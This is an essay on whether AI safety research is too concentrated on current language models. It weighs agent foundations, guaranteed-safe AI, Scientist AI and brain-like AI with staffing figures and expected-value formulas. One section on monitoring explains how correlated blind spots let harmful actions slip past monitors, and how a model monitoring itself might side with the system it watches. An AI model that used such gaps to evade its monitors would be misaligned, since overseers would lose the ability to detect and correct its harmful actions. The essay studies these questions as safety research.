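The projects in *Shallow review* show a similar pattern. Agent foundations, guaranteed-safe AI, Scientist AI and brain-like AI account for 23 of roughly 800 links, or about 3 per cent. Including everything else the review files under theory raises the share to nearly a tenth. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and admit they mostly capture work that is easy to write up. A commenter also found invented titles in one section.

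Silva criticises a different kind of concentration. About 94 per cent of safety papers rely on automated scores, while about 1 per cent study people. Only 11 per cent mention harm to people or social groups, and none names Black communities, though this is partly because Silva's definitions assign most work on social bias to ethics. Neglecting studies of people could also mean missing findings that transfer across architectures. For example, a study of why doctors trust a machine's bad advice may hold for any machine that gives advice.

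### Why safety researchers converge too

Safety research has followed the leading systems before. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed papers, found that a significant portion were about safe reinforcement learning, which tries to stop agents from doing damage while they learn by trial and error.

The pressures that concentrate AI research in general also apply to safety research. Researchers can easily download an open-weight language model to study, but no advanced brain-like AI is available. Experiments on current models also produce scores within weeks, and conference reviewers know how to judge them. Even LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build a different kind of AI, has used existing models. Its research page describes an experiment that tested whether Llama, Olmo and Qwen models could detect disturbances to their own activations.

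Employment adds to this, because safety staff at AI companies have access to their employer's models and good reason to study them. McAleese counts 90 such staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, which is probably an underestimate. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that every organisation develops some groupthink, and that at an AI company it favours optimism about the company's own approach.

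John Wentworth, a theoretical alignment researcher, makes the harshest version of this criticism in *The Field of AI Alignment*, from December 2024. He compares most safety researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. In his example, Alice spends a few months trying to work out how to find out what a model knows when its answers don't reveal it. She correctly realises she is getting nowhere and moves to governance work. Bob works on having AIs debate each other, gets some small results and keeps his funding. In Wentworth's view, Bob's output is easy to measure but hasn't helped with any problem likely to decide whether humanity survives.

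Selection of this kind can reshape a field quickly. If 100 people start on a hard problem and half of those remaining leave each year, about 12 are left after three years. If 100 start on an easy problem and a tenth leave each year, about 73 are left. The easy problem then has 85 per cent of the researchers, even though nobody decided that it mattered more.

Wentworth adds that people shy away from a problem when they don't see how to start, and later find reasons why an easier one is useful. He also thinks a company that wants to build powerful AI quickly will adopt whichever theory of safety allows it to. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc and letting them form their own community.

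In the essay, Wentworth assumes that most researchers are working on the wrong problems, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. He concedes that selection would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones. A later reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensibly prioritising problems on which people can make progress, and that he had misjudged the technical background of new researchers. Wentworth's model explains well why the field could neglect hard problems, but it can't show that the neglected problems are the important ones.

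Another, more specific explanation for the decline of theory is that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which pioneered agent foundations, more or less declared defeat. According to a commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment*, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed.

### Work that depends less on today's models

Four agendas start from something other than current language models, though two of them still rely on deep learning:

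| Agenda | Staff in McAleese's list | Work in *Shallow review*, 2025 | Role of deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 8 | 10 | None required |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 1 | 5 | Finds proofs, which a simpler program checks |
| Scientist AI | 10 | 2 | The predictor is a neural network |
| Brain-like AI safety | 1 | 6 | Aimed at a different learning algorithm |

Agent foundations tries to define agency, goals and optimisation precisely enough to prove things about any powerful AI. One problem it studies is self-modification, including how to ensure that an AI with acceptable goals keeps those goals in any successor it writes. The problem is much the same for a transformer, a brain-like system and a hand-written program. The work has mainly produced definitions and theorems, with little that a developer could apply to a model today. MIRI closed its technical programme in 2024. McAleese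 lists ten people there, more than the eight who remain at three smaller groups.

*Shallow review* also describes a small theoretical agenda designed around the problem of transfer. Its proponents expect that probes and steering would fail if AI moved to, say, brain-like chips, so they look for ways to infer a system's goals regardless of what it runs on.

Guaranteed-safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a proof that an AI's output meets the specification within that model. A gatekeeper program releases only outputs that come with a valid proof. Proofs can be very hard to find but are comparatively easy to check. To prove that a power grid will settle after a disturbance, for example, an AI can look for a quantity that keeps falling until the grid is stable, much as a marble in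 a bowl loses energy until it rests at the bottom. A small trusted program can then check the quantity, whatever kind of AI found it.

The UK's research agency ARIA has funded a programme along these lines since 2024. Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, planned to pay for specialised AI that would write the proofs. He explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he dropped the plan because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the same abilities anyway. His successor, Ammann, reports in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs, with cybersecurity as the first application. The programme ends in 2027.

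Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now aims mainly to make software and infrastructure more secure. That work would be useful whatever kind of AI comes next, but the programme is no longer mainly a plan for controlling the most powerful systems. It also relies on current AI agents for much of the work. Ammann lists as an open question whether alignment methods will still work after "paradigm changes".

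Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, wants to build a safer kind of AI instead of finding safety methods for whatever AI gets developed. His proposed Scientist AI would be a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data would mark most text as something somebody said, and only a few items, such as proved theorems and measurements, as facts. If many documents say the Earth is flat, the network should look for the best explanation of why people wrote that, such as a shared false belief. Developers would never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer, so it should have no incentive to manipulate anyone. It could check another AI's proposed actions and block those too likely to cause harm.

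Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They reason that to cause serious harm, a predictor would have to understate the danger in its answers to many questions. If a network had a one in ten chance of making the necessary error on each of 50 independent questions, the chance of making all 50 errors would be 10^(−50). But a hidden goal could produce all 50 errors together, so the argument depends on training not pushing the network towards such a goal.

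The proof doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that contain the predictor. Bengio and colleagues also specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but they don't give a finished algorithm for it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in April 2026, Bengio said that a rough prototype was still to come and that the guarantees would require training a model from scratch. LawZero (2026) has since received computing resources from Nvidia to train and test the main components. According to Wiblin, the interviewer, critics think the approach would be less solid in practice and might arrive too late.

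Bengio stresses that Scientist AI can reuse today's networks, raw data and most training techniques. This makes it cheaper to try, but it also means that Scientist AI is a hedge against the failure of companies' current training methods and wouldn't help if deep learning itself failed.

Steven Byrnes's work on brain-like AI comes closest to preparing for a different learning algorithm. In *My AGI safety research*, he reports progress during 2024 on how compassion and the urge to follow norms might work in the brain. He spent 2025 trying to turn this into a method for AI and compares the work to "laboriously wading through mud, waist deep". *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* describes the central problem as what to write in the reward function so that the AI cares whether people live or die, and nobody knows the answer. Since brain-like AI would learn from rewards, an answer might also help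 with neural networks trained mainly by reinforcement learning.

### What the odds imply

Let q be the chance that the systems that matter resemble today's, and t the share of current safety work's value that would transfer if they don't. The expected share of value that the work keeps is:

value kept = q + (1 − q) × t

With q = 0.8 and t = 0.3 this is 0.86, and with q = 0.5 and t = 0.1 it is 0.55. Even with the more pessimistic numbers, current work keeps more than half its value. But where the next researcher should go also depends on how many people already work in each area.

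Suppose that each doubling of an area's staff adds the same amount of progress. The best policy is then to divide staff in proportion to each area's expected value. Work on alternatives pays off only if today's approach gives way and the researchers guessed correctly what would replace it. If g is the chance of a correct guess, their ideal share of the staff is:

share for alternatives = (1 − q) × g / (value kept + (1 − q) × g)

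If the chance of guessing correctly is one in five, the optimistic numbers give 0.04 / 0.90, or 4.4 per cent, close to the 4 per cent in McAleese's list. The pessimistic numbers give 0.10 / 0.65, or 15 per cent. Halving the chance of a correct guess roughly halves both results.

The formula gives the alternatives no value if today's approach continues. If they kept a tenth of their value in that case, their ideal share on the optimistic numbers would rise from 4.4 to 12 per cent. Proof-checking tools and the theory of self-modification are therefore better bets than a method that suits only one imagined successor.

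Researchers can also make their existing work transfer better, for example by testing each new interpretability tool on a recurrent or latent reasoning model as well as on a standard transformer. Raising t from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the value kept from 0.86 to 0.90. Such testing takes far less work than starting a new agenda, but it prepares only for modest changes in design.

None of these numbers is a measurement, and the doubling rule is only a convenient assumption. If an agenda needs a critical mass, as in some of Kitcher's cases, eight people in three groups may achieve almost nothing, and adding two more wouldn't change that.

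The choice also depends on how much time is left. If dangerous AI is three years away, it will probably resemble today's AI and new theory has little time to mature, so concentrating on current approaches makes sense. If it is 20 years away, q is lower and slow research has time to produce results. Researchers could also avoid guessing by waiting until a rival approach shows promise and switching then, but that works only if they get years of notice. They might get very little if Byrnes is right that a brain-like system could train on a single gaming GPU.

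### The case for staying with current models

Working with real systems lets researchers find out that they are wrong, while a theory about a system nobody has built can stay wrong for years without anyone noticing. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an earlier essay, argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often using crude tricks, and that progress in making these systems safe will probably come the same way. Current models also give researchers shared tools, and problems that are urgent because the models already act on real computer systems.

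In his interview with Bengio, Rob Wiblin described a line of reasoning common in the field. If the risk of disaster is 50 per cent and fixing the most reckless practices would cut it to 10, that gain of 40 percentage points is four times the gain from using a much better method to remove the remaining risk. Bengio had said earlier in the interview that even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe is unacceptable to him. He replied to Wiblin that the approaches don't exclude one another and that the field should try them all.

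The reply leaves open how to divide a limited number of people. Wiblin's figures describe the value of a whole programme, and the next researcher to join adds only a small part of the 40 points. Hundreds of people are already improving current models and two dozen are working on alternatives, so one more person could add more value in the smaller group, even if the larger programme is worth far more.

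ARIA's experience supports concentration more directly. Dalrymple said the selection for the specialised AI work would more likely than not have ended with no winning team, because general models were improving so fast. But the same progress made the tools for checking proofs more useful. An alternative has a better chance if it benefits from progress in mainstream AI than if it competes with it.

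Company research may leave gaps even among approaches that suit current models. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, from 2024, examined 61 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and identified three subjects that might progress slowly without outside support: safety by design, the safety of many interacting AIs, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it. These findings are over two years old, but they show that funders can spread their bets without leaving deep learning.

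### Is one kind of AI easier to make safe?

One clear advantage of a monoculture for safety is that researchers have only one kind of system to understand. McAleese lists 122 people at interpretability organisations. If the leading laboratories used five unrelated designs, an even split would leave about 24 people for each. When the designs are similar, a flaw or remedy that one laboratory finds is likely to matter to the others, and regulators can ask them all for similar tests.

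The disadvantage is that similar systems may fail together. Suppose a monitor misses 10 per cent of harmful actions. Adding a second monitor that also misses 10 per cent, but independently, reduces the undetected share to 1 per cent. If half of each monitor's misses come from shared blind spots, about 5 per cent go undetected, and if the second monitor is an exact copy of the first, the share stays at 10 per cent.

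This matters because companies may use a model to supervise itself. Wiblin pointed out that Anthropic had chosen its Mythos model to monitor Mythos because weaker models did this less well. He thought a monitor built very differently could be worth having even if it were much less intelligent, because it would be less likely to side with the system it was watching. The field could therefore keep most of the benefits of uniformity and still gain a good deal from a few monitors with different training.

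### Would funding rivals speed up dangerous AI?

Studying the safety of a rival approach is different from helping to build it. If funders helped a rival succeed, they would reduce the chance that the AI that matters resembles today's, which would make existing safety research less valuable. Lowering that chance, q, from 0.8 to 0.7, with t at 0.3, cuts the value kept from 0.86 to 0.79. A new kind of AI would have to be enough safer to make up for that loss and for any faster progress.

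Scientist AI shows how hard this is to judge. Bengio told Wiblin that it might be more capable than current models because it would reason in a more structured way. He also plans to turn the predictor into an agent by asking it which actions are most likely to achieve a goal safely. Someone else could drop the safety requirement, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't prevent people from using the predictor inside an agent. The extra danger may be small if companies would build equally capable agents anyway, but larger if the predictor's method of reasoning is a real advance.

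Mainstream safety funding can speed up capabilities too. ARIA is releasing its tools openly, partly so that leading laboratories can use them to train models that are better at formal reasoning. Dalrymple calls this a "win-win", because better models would make the tools more useful, and a proof checker is harder to cheat than an ordinary test. But reasoning skills learned on proofs may also help a model with tasks where no proof checker verifies its work.

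Funders can lower the risk by choosing which part of a rival approach to support. Research into what makes people compassionate would help make a brain-like AI safe, and would do less to help anyone build one than research into how the cortex learns. Safety research can't always be separated from building the AI, since researchers will eventually need a working system to test their ideas about compassion. A small system may be enough for the first tests, as small Mamba models were for interpretability.
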